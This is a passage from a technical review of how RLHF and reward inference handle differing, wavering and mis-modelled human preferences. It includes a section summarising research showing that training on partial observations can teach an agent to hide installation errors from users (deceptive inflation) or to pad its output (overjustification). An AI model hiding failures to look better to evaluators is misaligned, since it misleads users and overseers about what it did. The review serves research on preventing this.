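Here η_k is the current estimate of type k's share of the population, and P_k is the probability model k assigns to each of the annotator's choices. The maximisation step sets η_k to the average of γ_ik over annotators and retrains model k with each annotator's choices weighted by γ_ik.

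Because identical models would stay identical, the researchers start from groups found by a simpler clustering algorithm.

The method was tested on simulated people who each make only one choice, picking the phrase that best suits their personality. Two personalities are mirror images of each other, and each makes up 30% of the population. A third makes up the other 40%. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

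| Training | First personality | Its mirror image | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate models, known personalities | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

In two-way choices, the mirror-image groups cancel out, so the data contain information only about the third personality. Adding a third option improves accuracy for both mirror-image groups, but accuracy remains far below the level possible when the personalities are known. The theorem also does not apply to this test, because the features do not vary continuously. Each phrase scores −1, 0 or 1 on a single trait.

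### Differing, wavering and having no preference

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) uses no reward function and considers one question at a time. A person's hidden response is +1 if they prefer A, −1 if they prefer B, and 0 if they have no strict preference, which covers ties, refusals and options they can't compare. Including 0 is realistic, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes answer without any underlying preference.

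Let m be the average of a person's hidden responses if they faced the question many times, and let a be the probability that they have no strict preference. Three quantities describe the population:

- the average preference μ, which is the mean of m over people;
- persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance of m between people;
- the non-binary share α, which is the mean of a over people.

When the form forces a choice, the model assumes that people without a preference toss a fair coin. A then gets a share (1 + μ)/2 of the votes, whatever τ and α are. An even split fits three very different populations:

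| Population | μ | τ | α | Votes for A | Change their answer when asked again | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always want A, half always want B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Uneven votes are only slightly less ambiguous. If someone has no preference with probability a, their average response is at most 1 − a away from zero. Therefore α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ², and Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits is possible. If A gets 70% of the votes, μ is 0.4, so α could be anything from 0 to 0.6. If α is 0, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

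#### Asking again and allowing abstention

Asking the same person twice identifies persistent disagreement. Write the two forced answers as Y₁ and Y₂, each +1 or −1. For a given person, both have mean m. If they are otherwise independent, their product has mean m². Averaging over people gives

E[Y₁Y₂] = E[m²] = μ² + τ

Since the votes determine μ, subtracting μ² leaves τ. Equivalently, two different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, while one person gives two different answers with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2, so the difference between these rates is τ/2.

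Allowing people to abstain identifies α, the share who abstain, and μ, the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. It cannot identify τ, because a single answer does not show whether the person would give it again.

Suppose that 45% of people always want A, 15% always want B, 10% waver evenly and 30% have no preference. Each way of asking gives different data:

| Format | Result |
|---|---|
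| One forced choice | A 65%, B 35% |
| The same forced choice twice | A twice 55%, B twice 25%, one of each 20% |
| One choice, abstention allowed | A 50%, B 20%, abstain 30% |

The forced choices give μ = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. In the repeats, the product of a person's answers is +1 for 80% of people and −1 for 20%, so it averages 0.60. This gives τ = 0.60 − μ² = 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51. The abstentions give α = 0.30. The remainder, 1 − μ² − τ − α = 0.10, is the share of people who waver.

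#### When people do not fit the model

The repeat calculation fails if people remember their first answer and try to be consistent. If everyone answered at random the first time and then repeated that answer, τ would appear to be 1 even though nobody had a preference. Researchers could reduce this problem by leaving time between the two questions.

People without a preference may also favour the longer answer or the one listed first instead of choosing evenly. In that case, forced choices and choices that allow abstention would give different values of μ. Researchers could check for this difference.

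A high τ does not explain why people differ. They may have different values or may have read the instructions differently.

Saravanan and colleagues propose asking for more information when α exceeds a threshold, personalising when only τ exceeds its threshold, and otherwise treating disagreement as noise. They set both thresholds to 0.15 in their simulations. In the worked case, α is 0.30, so following this rule would mean asking for more information, even though 60% of people have firm and conflicting views that personalisation could serve.

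For one question with τ and α at least 0.13 from the thresholds, guaranteeing the rule's result with 95% confidence takes about 36,000 forced choices, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 answers with abstention allowed. This bound is cautious, and the rule worked reliably in simulations with 512 forced choices and at most 64 of each of the other kinds. Estimating the average τ over many questions would need far fewer labels per question, because the gap between the two disagreement rates can also be averaged across questions.

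All the validation data are simulated from the model that the theorems assume. The simulations therefore confirm the calculations but do not test whether people answer repeated questions independently, or whether they abstain when they have no preference.

### One policy for a mixed population

A developer who can't personalise has to choose one policy for everyone. Shirali and colleagues aim for the policy with the highest average reward across types of people, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They argue for an average because people's choices determine each type's rewards only up to a constant. Adding a constant to one type's rewards doesn't change how responses rank by average reward, but it can change which type is worst off, which affects a rule that maximises the lowest reward any type receives.

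(Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret of any type, meaning how much reward it loses compared with its own best policy. Constants cancel here too, because regret is a difference between rewards.)

DPO generally does not learn the average-reward policy because the average of people's choice probabilities differs from the choice probability at their average reward. Suppose a third of people prefer A by 6 and the rest prefer B by 2. A's average reward is 0.67 higher than B's, but people choose A only 41% of the time. DPO trained on this pair alone would assign B a reward 0.36 higher than A's.

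Shirali and colleagues prove that, as in the college-aid example, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices alone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also records how long each choice took, which makes it possible to estimate the average preference when rewards are linear.

#### Correcting DPO

Another way round the problem is to link labels from the same person. If d is a person's reward gap between A and B and d̄ is its average over people, then

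P(A over B) ≈ logistic(d̄) + ½ logistic″(d̄) Var(d)

DPO uses only the first term. Shirali and colleagues add the second and estimate the variance as

Var(d) ≈ [P(the same person chooses A twice) − P(A over B)²] / logistic′(d̄)²

The numerator equals τ/4 when everyone has a strict preference, so this is the repeated-question method converted into units of reward. No one has to answer the same question twice, because the researchers train a model on pairs of different questions answered by the same person, then use it to predict what would happen if the questions were identical.

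The approximation works best when people's reward gaps are similar. In the example with gaps of 6 and −2, it would give a variance of 3.4 instead of the true 14.2.

#### Using only unanimous votes

With much richer data, DPO can recover the right policy exactly. Suppose one person of each type labels every pair. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that everyone chooses A rather than everyone choosing B are the product of the individual odds:

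P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K)

If one annotator from each of K types compares two responses under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a unanimous vote favors the first response are K times the average reward gap. Fitting DPO to unanimous votes with the factor K included therefore gives the policy with the highest average reward. But unanimity can be rare. With three types and reward gaps of 6, −2 and −2, all three agree only 1.6% of the time.

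Shirali and colleagues prove that, when there are more than three types, direct methods can reliably find the best policy only by discarding every split vote. This holds for any loss that depends on the responses only through the probabilities the trained and starting models give them.

In a test with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text, using unanimous votes raised DPO's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers redrew the three votes on each pair until all three agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the discarded votes. For practical use, they suggest training a reward model for each type of user, averaging the models' scores and using the average to relabel the data for DPO. This uses all the votes but requires knowing each annotator's type.

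### Several labels from one person

Two choices from each person are enough to reveal two groups with opposite weights. Suppose half the people have a weight of 2 on some feature and half have −2, and each person answers two different questions in which option A has one more unit of the feature than option B. Each person has a 79% chance of choosing A both times or B both times, compared with 50% if everyone had a weight of zero.

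The derivative argument extends to this case. Let x₁ and x₂ be the feature gaps in the two questions. Differentiating the probability of choosing A both times once with respect to each gap, then setting both gaps to zero, gives ¼ × ¼ × E[w²]. This determines the average squared weight, which single two-way choices do not, and higher derivatives give the averages of the remaining even powers. Under the theorem's other conditions, a pair of two-way choices from each person therefore identifies the distribution of weights, provided each person's answers are independent given their weights. Chidambaram and colleagues write that a finite number of two-way choices per person is not enough, but their counterexample covers only one choice per person.

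Because VPL learns from several labels by the same annotator, it can find differences between people that are not visible in anonymous votes. MiCRo's first stage does not use annotators' identities, so it cannot distinguish two equally common groups with opposite rewards from one group that chooses at random.

Identifying how tastes vary in a population is easier than identifying one person's tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, when there are many features, identifying one person's tastes requires at least as many suitably different comparisons as there are features, and the person's choice probability in each. VPL has only a few labelled pairs from a new user, so it must infer the rest from patterns among other people. If the new user's tastes do not follow those patterns, the inference may be wrong.

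More forced choices would not help VPL distinguish wavering from having no preference. Someone who wavers evenly between A and B and someone who tosses a coin because neither appeals to them will both pick A about half the time, however often they are asked. Telling them apart requires a feedback form that lets people decline to choose.

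## What happens when the likelihood is wrong

The identifiability results so far assume that people respond as the likelihood model predicts. People get tired, miss things and plan badly, so every likelihood model is at least slightly wrong. In practice, it matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward.

### Behaviour alone is not enough

Suppose someone chooses A over B 88% of the time. A reward gap of 2 with β = 1 fits this. So does a gap of −2 with β = −1, which describes a person who wants B and usually picks the wrong option. Researchers exclude the second explanation by requiring β to be positive, but nothing in the person's choices supports that requirement.

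Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. Every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Observing the person in other environments can resolve much of the ambiguity that exists under a correct likelihood, but it does not necessarily resolve this one.

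The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, and find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the behaviour.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
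- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

A sensible explanation needs more detail because it has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if a researcher found that explanation, reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward would produce an almost equally simple one with the opposite reward.

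Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, and they support this with examples. Their argument is also about an unusually ambitious project, learning the planner and the reward together with no assumptions about either. They conclude that researchers need "normative assumptions" from outside the data. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, but a good fit to behaviour cannot show that it is right.

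### How far a small mistake can spread

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study models that are nearly right. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's true action probabilities and the assumed ones, and the inferred reward's error by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones.

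The first result is that when actions are continuous, for any dataset and any nonzero model error, however small, there is a possible demonstrator for whom the squared reward error exceeds half its maximum. In the example given, the action is a number between 0 and 1. A reward parameter θ near 0 favours low actions, and θ near 1 favours high ones. The demonstrator behaves as assumed, except that when θ is below 0.001, their tendency to pick actions in one tiny window is a billion times the usual.

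If that window is around 0.9 and 10⁻¹² wide, the quirk affects fewer than one choice in a thousand, and the KL divergence is only about 0.01. But if the single recorded action falls in the window, the assumed model gives an estimate of θ near 1 when the correct estimate is near 0.

This requires a bias aimed at exactly the action that ends up in the dataset, which is unlikely in practice. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a more encouraging result:

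expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average is over the states the demonstrator visits. The bound requires that the data single out one set of reward parameters and that the action probabilities be strongly log-concave in those parameters. Strong log-concavity means that the log-probability of any action, plotted against the parameters, curves downward everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further therefore cannot make the action more likely again. The demonstrator with the quirk violates this condition, because the odd action becomes a billion times less likely as θ passes 0.001 and then gradually more likely again.

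If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.08. Halving the divergence halves the bound. But c can be very small. For a Bradley–Terry choice, the curvature with respect to the reward gap is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and about 0.0025 at a gap of 6, which makes the bound a hundred times larger. If the data leave some direction undetermined, the likelihood is flat in that direction and there is no bound. This happens with demonstrations, which can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

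The bound also cannot be calculated from behaviour alone, because the divergence compares the person with the model at the true reward, which is unknown. The person who wants B but usually picks A fits a Boltzmann model perfectly at the wrong reward and very badly at the right one. The theorem therefore does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. A more accurate model of the person gives a tighter bound on the reward error, but we cannot tell from behaviour alone how inaccurate the model still is.

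#### The test with human data

Ten people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a network to imitate their pooled play. The unknown reward parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so assuming near-optimal play led to wrong estimates of where they were trying to land.

The researchers then mixed the near-optimal model with the imitation network in varying proportions. As the mixture moved towards the human policy, the error in the inferred position fell steadily, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the inference. This is reassuring, but the reward had only one unknown parameter, and the researchers knew which changes would make the model more accurate, which someone improving a human model by guesswork would not know.

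Simulated demonstrators who were still learning the game showed a similar pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion about learners in general. Even if a learner's average regret eventually vanishes, their behaviour may not reveal their full preferences, because they may never show how they rank the inferior actions. Assuming Boltzmann rationality restores a guarantee, but a perfectly Boltzmann learner would already have to know the value of every action.

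### Biases that help and biases that hurt

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of bias by changing parts of the Bellman equation. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some thought they had more control over chance than they did, and some weighed losses differently from gains. When the inference used the correct model of the bias, seven of the eight kinds could reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour did, if the bias had the right strength.

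One of their gridworlds has a large prize on the far side of a hole and sometimes a smaller prize nearby. A rational person walks around the hole to the large prize whether the small one is worth 1 or 0, so an observer can't infer the small prize's value from the walk. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the small prize if it is worth 1.

A driving simulation gave the same result. There were four possible reward functions, so guessing from the prior alone gives a log loss of log 4, or 1.386. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four, and the loss after watching them was 1.383. The loss after watching drivers who planned three steps ahead was 0.690.

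The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues assumed Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, the posterior was sometimes worse than the prior, so ignoring the behaviour would have been better. Approximate knowledge was often enough to avoid this. Choosing the right kind of bias with the wrong strength usually beat assuming Boltzmann rationality, and so did confusing two kinds of short-sightedness. (Fitting summed rewards to people who judge clips by regret is a milder mistake, since the result can still produce good behaviour.)

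All of these people were simulated. Real people have several biases at once, and a researcher would first have to find out which ones.

### Options the person never considered

A likelihood model can also be wrong about which options the person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper and larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

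Suppose the flashy packet is worth 1 more than the plain one under one reward and 1 less under another, and β is 2. If the shopper saw both packets, one purchase of the flashy one multiplies the odds of the first reward by 7.4, and ten purchases multiply them by nearly 500 million. If the shopper never noticed the plain packet, the odds should stay the same however many times they buy the flashy one.

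Freedman and colleagues tested five versions of this mistake on grids with patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best route from their own set of options, and the robot interpreted that choice using a different set. The regret in the table is the return the robot lost compared with using the correct set, so a negative value means the mistake helped.

| Robot's assumed set | Which sets contain the best route | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
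|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the person's | Both | Too confident | 0.04 |
| Larger than the person's | Both | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Both | Too confident | 0.00 |
| Larger than the person's | Robot's only | Not confident enough | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | Robot's only | Varies | 2.06 |

The last case is so bad because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose a person has only two terrible routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If every other route the robot considers is shorter and has less lava, the robot concludes that the person prefers longer routes with more lava.

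Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger choice set when in doubt, which makes this last case less likely. But the peanut robot went wrong because its assumed set was too large, so the advice reduces the damage but doesn't prevent all of it.

### Close, or hard to see?

Two answers can split the votes evenly because they are equally good, or because one contains an error that most raters miss. The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a reward gap near zero. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates the two cases by writing the log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j as

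ℓ_ij = η_ij + β_ij (R_i − R_j)

R is the reward a rater would assign after taking in everything relevant. The attention multiplier β_ij measures how much of the difference between the two answers affects the choice. The default η_ij covers influences unrelated to merit, such as which answer comes first or sounds more confident. A reward gap of 0.2 with a multiplier of 1 gives the better answer 55% of the votes, and so does a gap of 2 with a multiplier of 0.1.

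The formula is based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. In that theory, the multiplier is 1 divided by the effort required to get information, so it is lower for answers that are harder to check.

#### The cycle test

A Bradley–Terry model fits exactly only if odds multiply along a chain, so that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. In Xing's log form of this rule, the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons must add up to zero, so for three answers ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA = 0. The rule holds if attention is equal for every pair and there are no defaults, because the sum is then β(R_A − R_B + R_B − R_C + R_C − R_A) = 0, but unequal attention generally breaks it.

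Violating this assumption can reverse a ranking even when most voters prefer the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The table uses one of the attention levels the paper considers, with the same number of votes on each pair.

| Pair | Reward gap | Attention | Votes for the better answer | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
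| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The log-odds around the loop sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 rather than zero, so no set of scores fits exactly. The best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. This follows from the Borda count theorem, because B wins 40% of its votes against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%, while A averages 60%. B gets the higher score because its advantage over C is easy to see.

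Scores can pass the cycle test and still be wrong. Suppose a careful answer has a reward 1 higher than a confident one, attention is 0.5 everywhere, and a confident tone adds 0.8 to the confident answer's log-odds of winning any comparison with a careful one. The careful answer then has log-odds of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and wins only 43% of the votes. A Bradley–Terry model can fit such data perfectly by counting tone as part of the reward.

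#### What votes cannot separate

Choice frequencies determine ℓ_ij but not the rewards, attention multipliers and defaults that produce it. For any candidate rewards and any attention multipliers, setting η_ij = ℓ_ij − β_ij (R_i − R_j) reproduces the data exactly. Ruling out defaults narrows the possibilities only a little, because any rewards that agree with every majority still fit once each pair's multiplier is adjusted to match ℓ_ij. In the example, A's reward could be 2 or 200.

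More votes, a larger reward model or a prior over rewards cannot remove this ambiguity. In a Bayesian model that included attention, the prior would determine how much of each split vote to attribute to inattention.

Even if researchers know the attention multiplier, they need many more votes when attention is low. Suppose the reward gap is either 1 or −1 and they want to be wrong about which at most 5% of the time. Under Xing's bound, they need at least 4 votes when the multiplier is 1 and at least about 325 when it is 0.1.

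#### Evidence from Chatbot Arena

Xing applied the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each chatbot as an item with one score. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, measured as a weighted sum of squares. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% one time in twenty.

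A single score per chatbot therefore fits closely but not exactly. After a correction for noise, the misfit is about 0.0013 bits per vote. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the evidence for cycles (p = 0.06).

The cause is also unclear. The votes combine many prompts and people, and different tastes can produce cycles even when everyone pays attention. Xing points out that the excess was largest for coding prompts, where answers are hard to evaluate. But there was no excess for mathematical prompts, which also take effort to check, and the data for each subject were too sparse for a reliable test.

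### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Careful raters can still misjudge a trajectory when they can't see all the evidence. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that an evaluator sees only some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses by the expected return under that belief. Ordinary RLHF doesn't model this belief, so it learns how good a trajectory looks to the evaluator, which can differ from its true return.

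In one example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −3, a hidden failure −4 and not trying 0. A user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 70% chance that it did not try. The user therefore values the empty log at 0.3 × −4 + 0.7 × 0 = −1.2, which is better than the −3 for a visible failure. Training on this user's choices rewards hiding errors. It would discourage hiding them if the user put the chance of a hidden failure above 75%.

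Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose a successful installation prints nothing by default, and the user thinks that no output often means the agent skipped the job. The agent can then score better by printing a long log that proves it succeeded, even though the user would rather not read it.

Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation and ordinary RLHF rates a suboptimal policy as optimal, that policy must show at least one of the two failures. The comparison is with a truly optimal policy that RLHF does not rate as optimal.

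Modelling the user's beliefs correctly can help. In four small tests with a simulated user, RLHF with the correct belief model found the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. One of the three successes was luck, because the feedback did not determine which policy was best. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the user's choices determine only an average of the two rewards. When the feedback determines the return up to a constant, small mistakes in the belief model cause only small errors. Specifying a real user's beliefs about a complex system is much harder than in these examples.

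### Confident and wrong

As data accumulate, a posterior concentrates on the best-fitting rewards, and it narrows at much the same rate whether they fit well or badly. In Xing's three-answer example, a Bradley–Terry model with a flat prior would typically give these results:

| Votes on each pair | Uncertainty in the gap between A and B (standard deviation) | Posterior probability that A is better than B |
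|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | Less than one in a trillion |

A is better, and 60% of raters say so. The standard deviation measures how precisely the votes determine the scores if the model is right, so it doesn't include the chance that the model is wrong. Training several reward models on the same votes with the same likelihood would not fix this, because they would tend to give the same wrong answer.

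In this example, researchers could notice the problem by comparing predictions with votes, because the model predicts that A beats C 73% of the time and the true figure is 60%. Other mistakes don't show up in this comparison. A model can predict every vote correctly and still count a confident tone as part of the reward, or infer that the peanut buyer likes flashy packets.

### Remedies and their limits

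#### Estimating β and biases

When a model learns from one kind of feedback, assuming the wrong β only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point for noisy experts. When a model combines several kinds of feedback, the wrong β can do real damage, as MAVRL's tests with corrupted demonstrations showed. Estimating a separate β for each kind helps with random noise but doesn't correct biases that many people share.

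Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead give every comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and

β = logistic(k(t − D))

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and a choice with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

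In one experiment, simulated raters chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The correct answer then wins only if a vote for it has more than three times the β of a vote for the biased answer. A fixed β cannot achieve this because it affects all votes equally. Language models gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, about 2% after training with fixed β values from 0.1 to 1, and 67.6% after training with a separate β for each comparison.

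The method depends on how well the language model recognises the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the model detected with over 85% accuracy, the method raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points over a fixed β. For the four kinds where the model's accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one percentage point. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model discount what people say they want risks paternalism.

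#### Tasks with known answers

Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the language model where it systematically picked the wrong answer as biased. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from simulated people's responses under known rewards. Tasks with known rewards also address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the person's mistakes are then the only unknown and researchers can measure them.

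Measuring people's mistakes on questions with known answers works only if they make the same mistakes on the tasks that matter. Questions with known answers are often easier to check, so people may miss less on them. Mistakes also vary between people. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected some people's log-odds six times as much as others'.

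#### Response times

Slow choices often indicate that two options are close. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A rater's evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the reward gap d, with random noise, and the rater chooses when the evidence reaches a barrier at a or −a. This gives

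P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ad))

mean time = a · tanh(ad) / d

If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the mean choice is tanh(ad). Dividing it by the mean time gives d/a, so the two averages determine the gap when the barrier is known.

Response times are most useful when the gap is large. With a = 1, gaps of 3 and 4 give the better option 99.8% and 99.97% of the votes, which are hard to tell apart, but the mean time falls by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25. Sawarni and colleagues designed a training loss in which small errors in the estimated times have only a second-order effect on the learned reward. Training with this loss worked better than training on choices alone on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

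Their model assumes that everyone shares a reward function. The main analysis also assumes that the barrier and the reading time are known, though reading time may depend on the text. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that real response times often correlate with reward gaps inferred from choices. However, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times.

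Xing recommends response times as a way to distinguish close answers from answers whose differences are hard to see. In the experiment with tilted bars, the mean time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. But the drift-diffusion model suggests that times can reveal only one kind of inattention:

| Reason for the near-even split | Drift | Barrier | Votes for the better answer | Mean time |
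|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap, careful rater | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Large gap, hasty rater | 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.01 |
| Large gap, mostly unnoticed | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.00 |

A hasty rater is easy to spot, but one who reads carefully and still misses most of the difference between two answers looks exactly like a rater comparing answers that are nearly equal.

#### Better evaluation conditions

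The remaining option is to help people see what matters before they choose. When evaluators see only part of a system's behaviour, Lang and colleagues suggest combining many easily collected judgements with a few based on full information, or letting evaluators question the system about what it did. Questioning works only if researchers can get truthful answers, which is an unsolved problem.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends checking whether people's answers are consistent. This can catch careless or arbitrary answers, but not a stable bias or a flaw that everyone misses every time.

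Xing proposes experiments that vary how much time, information and AI assistance raters get. Comparing quick and careful judgements of the same pairs would show which near-even splits hide a large reward gap, at least where the careful raters can detect it.
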